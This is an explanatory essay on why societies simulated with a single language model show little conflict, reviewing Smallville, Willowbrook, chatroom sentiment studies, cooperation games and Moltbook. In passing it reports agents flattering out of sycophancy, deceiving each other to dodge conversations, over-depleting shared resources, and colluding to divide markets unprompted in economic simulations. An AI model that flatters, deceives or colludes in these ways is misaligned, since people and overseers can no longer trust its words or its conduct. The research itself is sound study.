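# Why Simulated Societies Run on One Language Model Show So Little Conflict

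## One model in every role, and what counts as conflict

A one-model society is a simulation in which a single language model plays every character. Researchers use such societies to study how groups form conventions, share resources and quarrel, and to learn how AI systems may behave once they deal mostly with each other. The characters tend to get along well. They greet each other warmly, accept most proposals and seldom object, and a designer who wants conflict usually has to write it into the scenario. Yet when the simulated world contains a limited stock, such as fish in a lake, equally courteous characters have taken so much that the stock collapsed. The courtesy therefore needs both an explanation and a more careful description than "no conflict".

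### How one model fills a town

A language model produces a continuation of the text it is given, called the prompt. Its output depends on the prompt and on its weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and stay fixed during a simulation. A designer gets a baker, a mayor and a thief out of one model by giving it three different prompts. Each prompt contains a persona (a written description of the character), a record of what the character has seen and done, and the actions currently available. The model writes a reply, a program turns the reply into an action and adds the outcome to the record, and the cycle repeats. This loop of role, memory and actions is called an *agent*.

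*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such society works, a grid world where five agents gather apples. At every step the software calls the model once per agent. Each call includes the rules, an 11-by-11 view of the squares around that agent, its last 15 steps, whatever it has seen the others do, and its own notes. The model returns one action and at most one edit to the notes. Agents cannot talk to each other or see each other's notes or scores. After each trial the model rewrites each agent's notes into a short list of lessons, and the agent starts the next trial with a text file containing that list and a log that the software keeps.

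A simulation also needs something to carry out the agents' actions. In a grid world, ordinary code does this. In looser worlds, where a character may attempt anything a sentence can describe, a game master does it. Concordia, a simulation library from Google DeepMind, borrows this role from tabletop role-playing games. According to *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024), the game master keeps the state of the world consistent, tells each agent what it can observe, decides what an attempted action brings about, and settles actions that clash. It can also withhold information. In the original Concordia paper, *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), the component that tracks locations gives each player only that player's own location. Turn order is a further choice. *Multi-Actor Generative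 Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes versions where everyone acts at once, where agents take turns, and where anyone may act at any time.

These details directly affect conflict. If two agents reach for the last loaf at the same instant, the game master decides who eats. A game master that is itself a language model could also narrate a compromise that neither agent proposed, and the clash would not appear in the record.

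Personas shape agents' behaviour less than one might hope. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* that most studies of agent behaviour run every agent on one model. They built a simulated social network with several models and rotated which model played which persona. With two models, the choice of model explained 10.2% of the variation in how many comments a post drew, and the persona explained 8.6%. With four models, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%. Word patterns alone identified the underlying model 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. The experiment measured attention, not cooperation, but it fits the argument of Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that agents drift towards an "average persona" and that varied descriptions do not guarantee varied behaviour.

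### Assistant training

A *base model* has only been through pretraining, which teaches it to predict the next word across a vast body of text. It will continue hostile text as readily as polite text. Developers then put it through assistant training, usually called post-training, in which it learns from examples of good answers and often from human ratings of which of two answers is better. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes the data for this stage as curated for helpful, polished answers that raters prefer. One side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter whoever the model is addressing. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that this may make a friendly assistant a poor stand-in for people, because its characters are unrealistically agreeable.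 In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used records from 208,021 participants in behavioural experiments to compare base models with their assistant-trained versions. The base models predicted what people did better in almost every direct comparison. The average effect was small (about a tenth of a standard deviation for models trained to follow instructions), though it grew across successive generations of the Qwen family. The study measured human-likeness in general and didn't isolate agreeableness. Most simulation studies use assistant-trained models anyway, because they are easy to get and easy to prompt.

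### Three things that "no conflict" can mean

A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which one agent can gain only if another loses, whether or not anyone mentions it. *Expressed disagreement* is open objection, refusal or criticism in what agents say. *Harmful action* is behavior such as theft, overuse or lying. Reports of peaceful societies often do not distinguish the three.

Two bakers, Ines and Tom, share a village oven that has room for both, and each can sell everything they bake. When they argue all morning about whether rye is better than wheat, they are expressing disagreement without any conflict of interest, and nobody is harmed.

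If the oven could bake only one batch a day, Tom couldn't bake on any day that Ines did. Their interests would conflict even if Tom politely let her use it every morning and went home with nothing to sell.

Suppose Tom and Ines have the big oven again, and Tom tells her he has put out the fire when in fact he forgot. The bakehouse burns down and both lose the season. Tom has lied and caused damage, but he had nothing to gain, and neither of them has raised their voice.

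These senses of conflict can also occur together. Suppose the bakers share the small oven again and exchange compliments all day, but Tom sneaks in at night to use Ines's turn. There is a conflict of interest and a harmful action, yet anyone reading the daytime dialogue would see two friends. The collapsing fisheries are roughly this kind of case. A researcher who judges a society by its conversation measures only expressed disagreement.

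Conflicts of interest also require agents with separate interests. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, make individual objectives a precondition: an agent must be able to pursue its goal even when this works against the other agents or the system. A planner, a coder and a reviewer who build one program together have different jobs but no separate interests, while traders have separate interests even though they all want the same thing, profit. By this test, they find that the agents of Smallville, the best-known simulated town, shared cooperative goals.

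### Four explanations, and how to tell them apart

Smooth cooperation in a one-model society could have several explanations. The agents may *share values*, so each considers what happens to the others when it chooses. They may share only *polite habits*, because the model has learned how considerate people talk and talks that way whatever the payoffs are. The scenario may give them *nothing to fight over*. Or their interests may clash and the agents *do not see it*, because no prompt spells it out and no agent can detect it from its own view.

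All of these produce the same pleasant transcript. They come apart under pressure.

| Explanation | Cooperating becomes costly | Choices become private | The model reasons before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Agents go on cooperating at a loss, provided it helps somebody | No change | Little change; help goes where it is useful |
| Polite habits | Kind words continue while actions drift towards gain | Actions turn selfish once there is nobody to be polite to | Cooperation drops as payoffs displace the habit |
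| Nothing to fight over | Harmony ends when the cost is real | No change until there is a stake, then more taking in private | No change until there is a stake, then a move towards whatever pays |
| Unseen clash | No change until something makes the cost visible | No change | Behaviour shifts, towards grabbing or towards deliberate restraint |

The proviso about helping somebody matters because some models also pay when it helps nobody. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six copies of a model play a game about a shared disaster. Each player starts with 40 units and pays 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses 120, everyone loses their savings with probability *p*. If everyone pays an equal share, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 × (1 − *p*) on average, so the group does better by paying only when *p* is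 above one half. When *p* is zero, there is no disaster to prevent, but four of the five models still paid. Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 20.9 units on average, and Grok 4.20 paid 37.4.

Concern for others can't explain that. When the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's payment at zero risk fell to 0.3 units, but at a 10% risk it still paid 19.8, even though players in a group that paid nothing would have kept 36 each on average. Strong risk aversion could explain the payment at 10% risk, but not paying at zero risk. The added sentence barely changed Grok 4.20's behavior. These payments look more like the result of a default rule, "pay your share", than of a value.

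The habit may depend on particular words. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, ran the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. Three larger models cooperated in all 50 rounds. When the actions were renamed "Circle" and "Square" with the same payoffs, cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. Under the original names, step-by-step reasoning led Llama-3-70B to defect almost every time and moved the two Qwen models the same way less reliably. Both results are what we would expect if the models cooperate out of polite habit. The first also complicates the privacy column, because if the words trigger the habit, neutral labels will switch it off and hiding the choice won't.

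The explanation that simulated agents have "nothing to fight over" has a mild version and a radical one. In the mild version, the scenario is at fault, and a better one would bring out the conflict. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) defend the radical version in *Same Method, Different Task*, arguing that predicting text is a solitary act and that the predictor bears none of the consequences of what it describes. On this view, a payoff written into a prompt is only more description, and a model that reasons better will follow the described incentives more closely, whether they favor conflict or cooperation.

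Downes and colleagues' pilot had 540 agents request units from a common store over eight periods. When the payoffs were only words, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents made modest requests until the last period, when their requests jumped by 17.7 units. When an agent had to keep a reserve above zero or leave the game permanently, the jump was only 6.0 units. But 13 of those 60 agents went bankrupt, requesting an average of 13.4 units a period when they needed 13.75 to survive. They seem to have followed the story about restraint and overlooked the reserve, which was the only real constraint. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that the software granted every request in full, so no agent could affect another and there was no actual dilemma. Their pilot therefore can't distinguish the radical version from the mild one.

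For an unseen clash, the apple world offers a plausible case. In one of its games apples grow only while somebody cleans a river, and each agent sees only its own harvest. Cleaning fell to fewer and fewer agents over the trials, and Guo and colleagues suspect that agents credited good harvests to harvesting and overlooked the cleaners. Plain inability to work out the payoffs is a weaker candidate. When Huynh and colleagues asked in separate calls which strategy earned more, three of the five models mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, and then paid the same amount regardless. (A correct answer in one call doesn't show that the model did the sum in the call where it acted.)

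### Is it the shared model or the training?

Whichever explanation is right, there is a further problem. The agents in a one-model society share their weights, and nearly all the models in use have had assistant training, so the harmony could come from either.

Agents that share a model could avoid conflict without any goodwill. Every agent meets partners who behave as it does, so a fixed rule such as "pay an equal share" always works, and an observer cannot tell whether the agents are following such a rule or responding sensibly to the stakes. The difference shows when a different model replaces one of the copies. In the disaster game, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When one of the six was replaced by a Qwen3-235B agent, which tends to stop paying in the last round, the group reached the target in 11 of 30 games.

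Separating the effect of assistant training from the effect of sharing one model requires four groups in the same scenario with the same personas: one base model in every role, a mixture of base models, one assistant-trained model in every role, and a mixture of assistant-trained models. If the assistant-trained groups stay harmonious even when mixed, but the base-model groups do not, training is the likelier cause. If harmony disappears whenever the models differ, the likelier cause is sharing one model. None of the experiments described here includes all four groups, though several include two.

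The evidence on mixing models points both ways. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired their three larger models with one another, and each pair cooperated in every round, so cooperation did not require identical weights. Pairing any of them with the smaller Llama-3-8B, which defects when it plays itself, led to mutual defection. A mixed society may fall apart only because one uncooperative model joined it, so the fair comparison is with one-model groups of each of its members. Guo and colleagues made that comparison with five assistant-trained models. In their orchard game, a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents kept the trees alive far longer than the other one-model teams did, but a mixed team of one such agent and four other models stripped the orchard as fast as those other teams. However, Guo and colleagues ran only three seeds per game.

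*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared base, example-trained and preference-trained versions of seven models, with copies of the same model playing each other for 200 rounds. When the models could see forty past rounds, assistant training lowered cooperation, contrary to what one would expect. In a game where each player gives up some of its own payoff to benefit the others, and with the most favourable payoffs on offer, base models cooperated 54.3% of the time, example-trained versions 15.9% and preference-trained versions 11.7%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos likewise found a tendency to cooperate already present in a base model, which would make pretraining a third possible cause of the low conflict, though they checked only one model. Neither experiment measured how warmly the agents spoke, and assistant training might make them speak more warmly even as they cooperate less.

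The base-model figure stayed between 52.9% and 54.3% as the payoffs became steadily worse for cooperators, close to the 50% expected from random choice. Researchers therefore have to check that a base model's choices respond to the payoffs before they interpret its cooperation as goodwill or its defection as conflict.

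## Smallville and the first reports of over-cooperative agents

Complaints that simulated characters get along too well go back to Smallville, the first famous simulated town. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) described it as a village in the style of the video game *The Sims*, where 25 agents lived through two days of game time. A single model, the gpt-3.5-turbo version of ChatGPT, wrote every resident's plans, thoughts and speech. The residents' behaviour was largely believable, as Park and colleagues had wanted, but some residents were too formal with their own families and too ready to agree. The researchers suspected that the model's training caused these errors.

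### How a resident remembers and plans

Park and colleagues wrote one paragraph about each resident. John Lin's describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who "loves to help people", loves his family very much and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The software split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored the pieces as John's first memories.

From there, three mechanisms produced his behaviour. The *memory stream* is a list of dated sentences about what the agent has done, seen or heard. Before each decision, the software scores every sentence for how recently the agent drew on it, how important the model rated it and how closely it matches the situation, then puts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt. In *reflection*, two or three times a game day, the model reads the agent's latest 100 records, draws general conclusions from them, such as that a student is dedicated to his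 research, and stores those as memories too. In *planning*, the model sketches the day in five to eight blocks, divides them into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and rewrites the rest of the plan if the agent notices something worth reacting to.

When two residents talk, the model writes one line at a time, working from a summary of the speaker's character, the speaker's memories of the other person and the conversation so far. What a resident hears goes into the same list as the resident's original description. Park and colleagues expected a resident's summary and behaviour to change as the list grew.

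### The Valentine's Day party

Park and colleagues gave one resident, Isabella Rodriguez of Hobbs Cafe, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m. Nobody else knew about it at first. Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them, and her friend Maria agreed to help decorate. Maria, whose persona gave her a crush on a student named Klaus, invited him to the party. At the end of the two days, Park and colleagues interviewed all 25 residents. Twelve besides Isabella knew about the party, and five of those twelve had attended. Each of the twelve had a record in their memory stream of the conversation in which they heard about it.

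The seven agents who did not attend the party are the closest example of agents declining something. Three had other commitments, including Rajiv Patel, a painter who said he was concentrating on his upcoming show. The other four told the interviewer they were interested, but they had made no plan to go.

Polite habits would produce kind answers with no follow-through, but poor memory explains those four agents at least as well. In another interview, Tom Moreno remembered that he was going to discuss the mayoral election with Isabella at the party, but he wasn't sure there was a party. The three agents who did have reasons for not attending gave them to an interviewer afterwards, which is easier than refusing the host.

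### Formal spouses and an obliging host

Mei Lin often greeted her husband, John, formally, asked politely about his day and ended the conversation with "It was good talking to you as always." Isabella's over-cooperation went beyond how she spoke. Other residents suggested additions to her party, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she rarely said no, even though the ideas didn't fit her interests or character. Over time her interests moved towards theirs, and when an interviewer asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

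Park and colleagues suggested that instruction tuning, the part of assistant training in which a model learns to follow instructions, might have caused both. Their experiment could not test this. They asked 100 people to rank interview answers for believability, removing the agents' memory, reflection and planning in stages but using the same model throughout. Without a base model or a second assistant-trained model in the town, they could not separate the effect of training from the effects of the personas and the software.

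Mei's formality with her husband is the better evidence for their explanation. Nothing in the personas called for it, so it most likely came from the model.

Isabella's compliance has other possible sources. She described herself as passionate about making people feel welcome and included, and a host like that might well accept every idea in character. Accepting also cost her nothing, because no resident lost anything if the party acquired a poetry corner. Even her new taste for literature could be a by-product of the memory system. Each suggestion became a record, a question about literature would bring up the records about Shakespeare, and the model would answer from those. (The question also invited a yes.)

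The residents did sometimes disapprove of each other. In a conversation with Isabella rather than Sam, Tom said he didn't like Sam Moore, who was running for mayor, and thought him out of touch. In another exchange Tom told John that Sam had been working hard in the community, and John told a user posing as a reporter that he, Tom and a third friend had all agreed to vote for Sam. Tom may have changed his mind, or the excerpts may come from different runs, so they don't show that he fits his opinions to his listener. They do show that the model can write a negative remark about a neighbour, which rules out the simplest explanation for the lack of conflict.

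### The same trait in later simulations

Park and colleagues expected later models to give designers more control over how agents talk. *Welcome to Willowbrook* describes a village that Sarah Mercer of Britain's Alan Turing Institute built on OpenAI's models, including the newer GPT-4. GPT-4 also reviewed the villagers' conversations and rated them highly for flow, context and relevance, but Mercer writes that an overriding "chirpiness" gave them away as machine-made. Mercer's explanation, close to that of Park and colleagues, is that learning from human preference ratings gives the model the persona of an encouraging, supportive chatbot, which shows through in the villagers.

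Instructions about tone helped, though some cheerfulness still came through. Without them, two villagers who met in the library spent three turns being delighted about a cup of coffee. With them, Noah the baker took Pedro's order in an exchange of sixteen words. But Pedro got his coffee just as readily. The instruction removed the warmth and left the agreement in place, which suggests that designers can adjust the two separately. (A café counter is admittedly a poor place to look for refusals.)

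Willowbrook's villagers could also lose their memories of friction. Every hour the model condensed each villager's memories to save space, and an agent can't hold a grudge over a quarrel its summaries leave out. In Sophia Davis's original memories of one breakfast, her husband Noah teases her about burning the kettle and she jokingly threatens to serve him charred water. In the condensed version, she makes tea and cooks without burning anything. Noah's condensed version kept his jokes about her cooking, so condensing doesn't always remove friction.

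*GATSim* (2025), a simulation of how people travel around a city, found over-cooperation in agents' decisions as well as in their speech. Its agents hardly ever rejected proposals from family or friends, and they responded too eagerly to events such as exhibitions, even though they had been given different personalities and preferences. This is somewhat stronger evidence than Isabella's party, because in a travel simulation each acceptance uses up part of the agent's day. However, a family outing involves little conflict of interest, and the agents' attempts to coordinate often failed despite their eagerness.

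Diamond and Banerjee (2025), in *I apologize for my actions*, simulated how information and misinformation travel by word of mouth. The agents resisted spreading misinformation, which Diamond and Banerjee consider a defect because it limits how well the agents can imitate people. According to their shorter version in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), the agents resisted unless someone deliberately encouraged them to spread rumours. In Smallville, by contrast, news of a party reached twelve agents from one sentence in one agent's memory. The two simulations differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a model that readily passes on invitations and holds back rumours would make a simulated village look kinder than a real one.

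The same agents also deceived and confronted one another. They used deception to avoid conversations. In the confrontations, an agent that had spread a rumour went to someone to check whether it was true or to apologise, and some agents later expressed remorse. By the distinctions drawn earlier, this is expressed disagreement and some lying, with very little at stake, and most of it tends towards repairing the relationship. Some of it may also be an artefact. Diamond and Banerjee found that their software sometimes leaked private information to an agent during an interaction, and that certain statements could sharply change how an agent behaved.

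### Peaceful agents or a peaceful script

All the towns so far share a weakness as evidence of over-cooperation, which is that their characters are written to get along. Smallville's residents start out as spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours who mostly think well of each other. The student Eddy Lin's listed traits are friendly, outgoing and hospitable. In Willowbrook, Brad and Pedro "work well together" and are friends outside work, and Noah loves spending time with his family. Even a model that could write a convincing feud would produce much the same village from these descriptions.

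The residents also had little to compete for. Smallville's server tracked where each agent was, what it was doing and which object it was using. Park and colleagues describe no money, rent or hunger that could put the residents' needs in conflict.

Two things in the town were still scarce, the office of mayor and the bathroom in the college dormitory. In a demonstration, a user speaking as John's "inner voice" told him that he was going to run against Sam, and John decided to run and told his wife and son. The user's one sentence created a conflict of interest, but Park and colleagues report no contest between the two men afterwards. The bathroom had room for one person, but some agents walked in while somebody else was inside because dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several. They did not notice this small clash, and Park and colleagues suggest making it visible by calling the room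 a "one-person bathroom".

Lee and colleagues extend their judgement on Smallville to its successors, finding that social simulations consistently give agents few individual objectives. One later simulation grew to 10,000 agents and produced political polarization, yet it kept the cooperative goals. The absence of conflict in such a simulation follows almost directly from its design. Lee and colleagues contrast these simulations with economic ones, where agents have separate interests and have colluded and divided markets between them without being told to.

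This judgement is slightly too harsh on Smallville. Rajiv pursued a modest individual objective when he put his own exhibition ahead of Isabella's party. The simulation never placed its agents in a situation where pursuing such an objective would disadvantage another resident, but they may have been able to put themselves first if it had.

The way researchers judge these simulations adds to the problem. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that designers typically optimise and validate their agents for staying in role and sounding plausible, when a scientific simulation needs a faithful account of how decisions come about. If the persona calls John kind and helpful, a John who cheats his customers counts as an error, so agents score better the more closely they follow their personas. The interview questions in Smallville covered self-knowledge, memory,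 plans, reactions and reflection. A typical reaction question was what the agent would do if its breakfast was burning. An agent could do well on all of these without ever choosing between its own interest and a neighbour's.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed the field and found that studies often judge simulations by whether the results look right. They list exaggerated politeness among the ways model text differs from human text, a difference other researchers have since measured in simulated chatrooms. They also warn that a model may reproduce a familiar social situation from its training text when the designer meant the behaviour to arise from the agents' interactions. In Smallville, this would mean that a prompt about a small town with a café, a park and a Valentine's party leads the model to imitate the many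 cosy stories set in such towns, and that the agents get along because characters in those stories usually do.

This possibility and the one that Park and colleagues proposed predict different behaviour in a different setting. For example, two residents might want Hobbs Cafe for the same evening, or John's pharmacy might have one course of medicine left for two sick neighbours. If the lack of conflict came from the script, residents whose personas gave them strong reasons to want the café or the medicine would start to compete for it. If it came from training, they would keep giving way, as Isabella did, though unlike her they would lose something by it. Neither Smallville nor Willowbrook included such a case, but in later simulated towns agents could steal and die.

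## Simulated chatrooms compared with human conversation

Mei Lin's formal goodbyes and the cheerfulness of Willowbrook were impressions, and people are often polite too, so a fair comparison requires scoring people and agents on the same scale. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) did this with 178,824 utterances from simulated chatrooms and 319,816 from conversations between people. The simulated characters were more positive, repeated each other more and used fewer words of disagreement. Bian and colleagues liken this to social desirability bias, people's tendency to present themselves in the most acceptable light.

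### How the chatrooms worked

The experiment covered eight models: GPT-4o, o3 and the older InstructGPT from OpenAI, three versions of Meta's Llama, and two DeepSeek models. All agents in a chatroom ran on the same model. Each agent received a role, which either the model or a person had written, and each group received a topic. In each setting, 30 of the 50 topics were debate questions, such as whether national security requires government surveillance. The model made up ten more, and the last ten were sets of three keywords, such as "Telephone, Google, Human".

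The agents spoke in a fixed order, two or three sentences at a time, and each saw everything said so far. An agent could stay silent if it had nothing new to add. The chat ended after a set number of utterances (30 in groups of up to five). The agents did not have to reach a decision and had nothing to win.

The human conversations came from two collections of text chats between pairs of paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In PersonaChat, each worker received a five-sentence persona and chatted in character with a stranger. In TopicalChat, the two workers read articles and fun facts and then discussed them for at least 20 turns.

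### Tone, repetition and words of disagreement

Bian and colleagues measured tone with VADER, a program that looks up words in a dictionary of positive and negative ratings and combines the ratings into a score between −1 and +1. The models scored higher than the human speakers, which shows their positivity bias. The partial exception was o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers. Its scores did not differ detectably from those of the people in TopicalChat, though they were higher than those of the people in PersonaChat. DeepSeek-Reasoner, the other reasoning model, was also less positive than the models that answer directly. Bian and colleagues suggest that reasoning disrupts the models' tendency to please. The chatroom results don't show whether reasoning also makes agents less generous, because the agents had nothing to give.

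To measure repetition, Bian and colleagues turned each utterance into a list of numbers with BERT, an older language model that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. If **a** and **b** are the lists for two utterances, their similarity is **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|), the cosine of the angle between them, which equals 1 when they point the same way. They compared each utterance with the one before it and with the same speaker's previous one. On both comparisons, every model repeated itself more than people did, and the utterances grew more alike over the first 30 turns. Except with the two reasoning models, words from the opening turn also influenced the rest of the conversation more than they do among people. For example, if the first speaker mentioned a park, the others kept talking about picnics in the park.

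Debate questions produced the most similar utterances of all. High similarity shows that the agents stayed on one narrow subject, but it doesn't show whether they agreed. "Surveillance keeps us safe" and "surveillance doesn't keep us safe" are about the same subject and use nearly the same words, so their lists of numbers will be close.

The evidence on disagreement comes from LIWC, a program that measures what share of a text's words falls into categories such as negation, emotion or family. The models used significantly fewer words of disagreement and negation than people. This is striking because most of the simulated chats were about debate questions, while the human workers had nothing to debate. The agents were more positive than people but used fewer emotional words overall. People also used more informal language, while the models used more words about reasoning and achievement.

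Bian and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for nearly every difference, but with half a million utterances even a trivial difference would produce a p-value that low. Counting words also misses polite opposition. If Tom the baker told Ines, "What a lovely idea, though I'd suggest the opposite", VADER would score the sentence as friendly and LIWC would find no negation in it. The results therefore show that the agents' speech is warmer, but they are weaker evidence about how often the agents held different views.

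### Does agreement feed on itself?

Bian and colleagues propose that agents in a group amplify each other's agreeableness. If training makes the first speaker warm, the second reads a warm message and replies warmly, and by the twentieth turn the prompt consists largely of other agents' encouragement.

Their main evidence is a test of group size with the smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, in rooms of 2 to 32 agents. Beyond five agents, the tone became steadily more positive as the group grew. Consecutive messages also became more alike in rooms of more than four agents.

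But larger rooms also had longer chats. The limit was 30 utterances for up to five agents, 50 for eight, 70 for twelve and 150 for 32, so the tone and the limit began to rise at the same room size. The feedback loop could explain a rise with length as easily as one with size, and the test can't separate the two effects. It also used only one small model. A more direct test would track the tone turn by turn in rooms of a fixed size. Bian and colleagues did that for similarity but not for sentiment.

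Another way to test the loop is to weaken it by adding human comments to what the agents read. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee did this in *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) while studying a different question. They took 120 posts from Reddit, a discussion site, and had GPT-5.2 play all the agents, which wrote 15 comments under each post. In some runs the agents started with only the post. In others they joined after 5, 15 or 25 real human comments, some of them rude. Each new comment joined the thread, so later agents in these runs read both human and simulated comments. If agents are pleasant mainly because the agents before them were pleasant, 25 human comments should bring them much closer to human tone.

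Reading human comments moved the agents' scores only part of the way toward the human averages. Without personas, the agents' average VADER sentiment score was 0.156 above that of the human commenters on the same posts. Opening a run with 25 human comments instead of none lowered it by 0.074, a change that just missed statistical significance. The agents' toxicity score, which estimates how likely a text is to be abusive or uncivil, was 0.080 below the human average and rose by only 0.012 with the 25 comments. What an agent reads may therefore explain a fair part of its cheerfulness, but very little of its low toxicity.

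### What raters reward

If agents stay warmer than people even in threads that people began, the most likely cause is assistant training. Bian and colleagues examined two collections of rated answers that developers use in such training. In PRISM, people scored models' answers from 0 to 100. In UltraFeedback, an AI model scored answers from 0 to 10. Bian and colleagues labeled answers above the midpoint of each scale preferred and those below it dispreferred, then scored the sentiment of both groups with VADER. The preferred answers were more positive in both collections, and the gap was larger in PRISM, which used human raters. Preferred answers also stayed closer in meaning to the question, which might help explain the repetition.

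A model rewarded for positive answers could well learn to be cheerful with everyone, including other agents. But the ratings show only that positive answers tend to get high scores, which could happen in at least two ways even if no rater prefers cheerfulness. First, the split at the midpoint pools answers to different questions. A request for birthday ideas calls for a cheerful answer that is easy to get right, while a question about a war calls for a grim answer that is easier to fault. Second, a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" contains a negative word and doesn't help the person, so it would get a low score from both VADER and the rater.

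Bian and colleagues accept that their evidence is correlational. To test for a causal effect, researchers would have to train two copies of the same base model, one on the original ratings and one on ratings balanced for tone, and put both into the chatrooms.

One part of the illusion, the excess of professionals, probably comes from pretraining text and not from raters. When the models invented the roles, professionals such as teachers and engineers made up between 27% and 62% of the characters, depending on the model, against about 10% of the world's workers. Farm workers, fishers and labourers in elementary jobs are 40% of the world's workers but never exceeded 6.4% of the characters, even though the prompt asked for ordinary people who follow the real distribution. Books are skewed towards professionals too, who account for 52% of all mentions of occupations in Google's digitised collection.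 The skewed cast may also have made the rooms calmer, though Bian and colleagues did not test whether a room of labourers and landlords would have talked differently.

### Harder comparisons with people

The human baseline came from paid strangers who had just met and wanted to finish a task, so they had good reason to be pleasant. If the models were warmer than these workers, the gap between the models and, say, neighbours in a planning dispute is probably wider. But the workers had no conflicting interests, so the comparison can't show how the models would talk in situations where people would quarrel. Bian and colleagues describe their setting as free of tension and leave open what competition or scarcity would do.

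Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, used conversations with more friction, taking 300 excerpts from business and academic meetings, government committees and public debates. They gave a model a summary of the meeting, its last 30 turns and a description of the participants, and asked it to write the next 30 turns for everyone. Another model, o4-mini, then rated how collaborative the generated turns were on a scale of 1 to 10. Its ratings matched those of human judges about as closely as the judges' ratings matched each other.

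The real continuations scored 5.7. Those by GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored between 8.6 and 9.9 when the models wrote one turn at a time, which is closest to how agents work. When a GPT model wrote all 30 turns at once, the score was at least 9.7. The models therefore wrote less conflict than the humans did, even when continuing conversations that began with human disagreement.

Kamoi and colleagues then listed ten kinds of difficult behaviour, including interrupting, dodging a question and persistently rejecting what others have agreed, and told the models to include them as often as the people in the transcript had. When the models wrote one turn at a time, GPT-4.1 fell to 1.3 and Claude Opus 4 to 1.4, while GPT-5.1 reached 4.5, compared with the human score of 5.7. GPT-4.1 matched the human score after further training on real conversations, but largely by repeating itself. In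 one of its meetings, a manager, a designer and an interface specialist say little to each other except "Exactly" and "That's right".

Human annotators checked 1,080 turns from a mixture of real and simulated conversations and on average marked only about four as persistent disagreement. Interruptions, repetition and evasive answers were far more common, so the low human score doesn't mean that people quarrel all the time. Much of what the models leave out is ordinary untidiness, and a simulated meeting could lack all of it and still contain a serious argument.

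Chakraborty and colleagues provide a baseline closer to everyday arguments, since nobody paid the Reddit users to take part. All of the users' comments date from before ChatGPT, so humans almost certainly wrote them. The agents in one condition also had richer personas than most. The researchers grouped real users by writing style, such as emotional venters and fast debaters, and gave each agent a style, an age group, a gender and five real comments to imitate. The personas cut the average comment from 79 words to 36, close to the human average of 34. They moved sentiment about halfway towards the human level but barely changed toxicity.

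### Moltbook, where the models differ

All the simulations so far in this comparison ran on one model at a time, so their pleasant tone could come from agents talking to copies of themselves. Moltbook makes it possible to test this, because its very large population of AI agents belongs to many different owners and runs on different models. The site, which is modelled on Reddit and opened in January 2026, lets agents post, comment and vote while people can only watch. Chakraborty and colleagues scored 485 of its threads in the same way as their other conversations.

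| Average per thread | People on Reddit | GPT-5.2, no persona | GPT-5.2 with personas | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (−1 to +1) | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.108 | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| Similarity between comments | 0.225 | 0.541 | 0.458 | 0.321 |

Moltbook's toxicity was about an eighth of the human level, and its tone was the most positive of the four. Its comments were less alike than those of the GPT-5.2 agents but more alike than people's. Mixing models therefore seems to make what agents talk about more varied without making them less warm, which suggests that the warmth comes from something assistant-trained models have in common. The comparison is loose because the Moltbook threads were about the agents' own subjects, while the others started from Reddit posts. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), which compared word use on Moltbook and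 Reddit, found the agents' writing emotionally flat, much as Bian and colleagues had in their chatrooms.

People also influenced what the agents did. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined the site's first nine days and found that activity peaked during American and European business hours, which suggests that many owners were steering their agents. About one agent in seven appeared to belong to a coordinated group. Average sentiment fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours as many newcomers joined. A larger crowd of agents isn't always more cheerful, though this one included a lot of spam.

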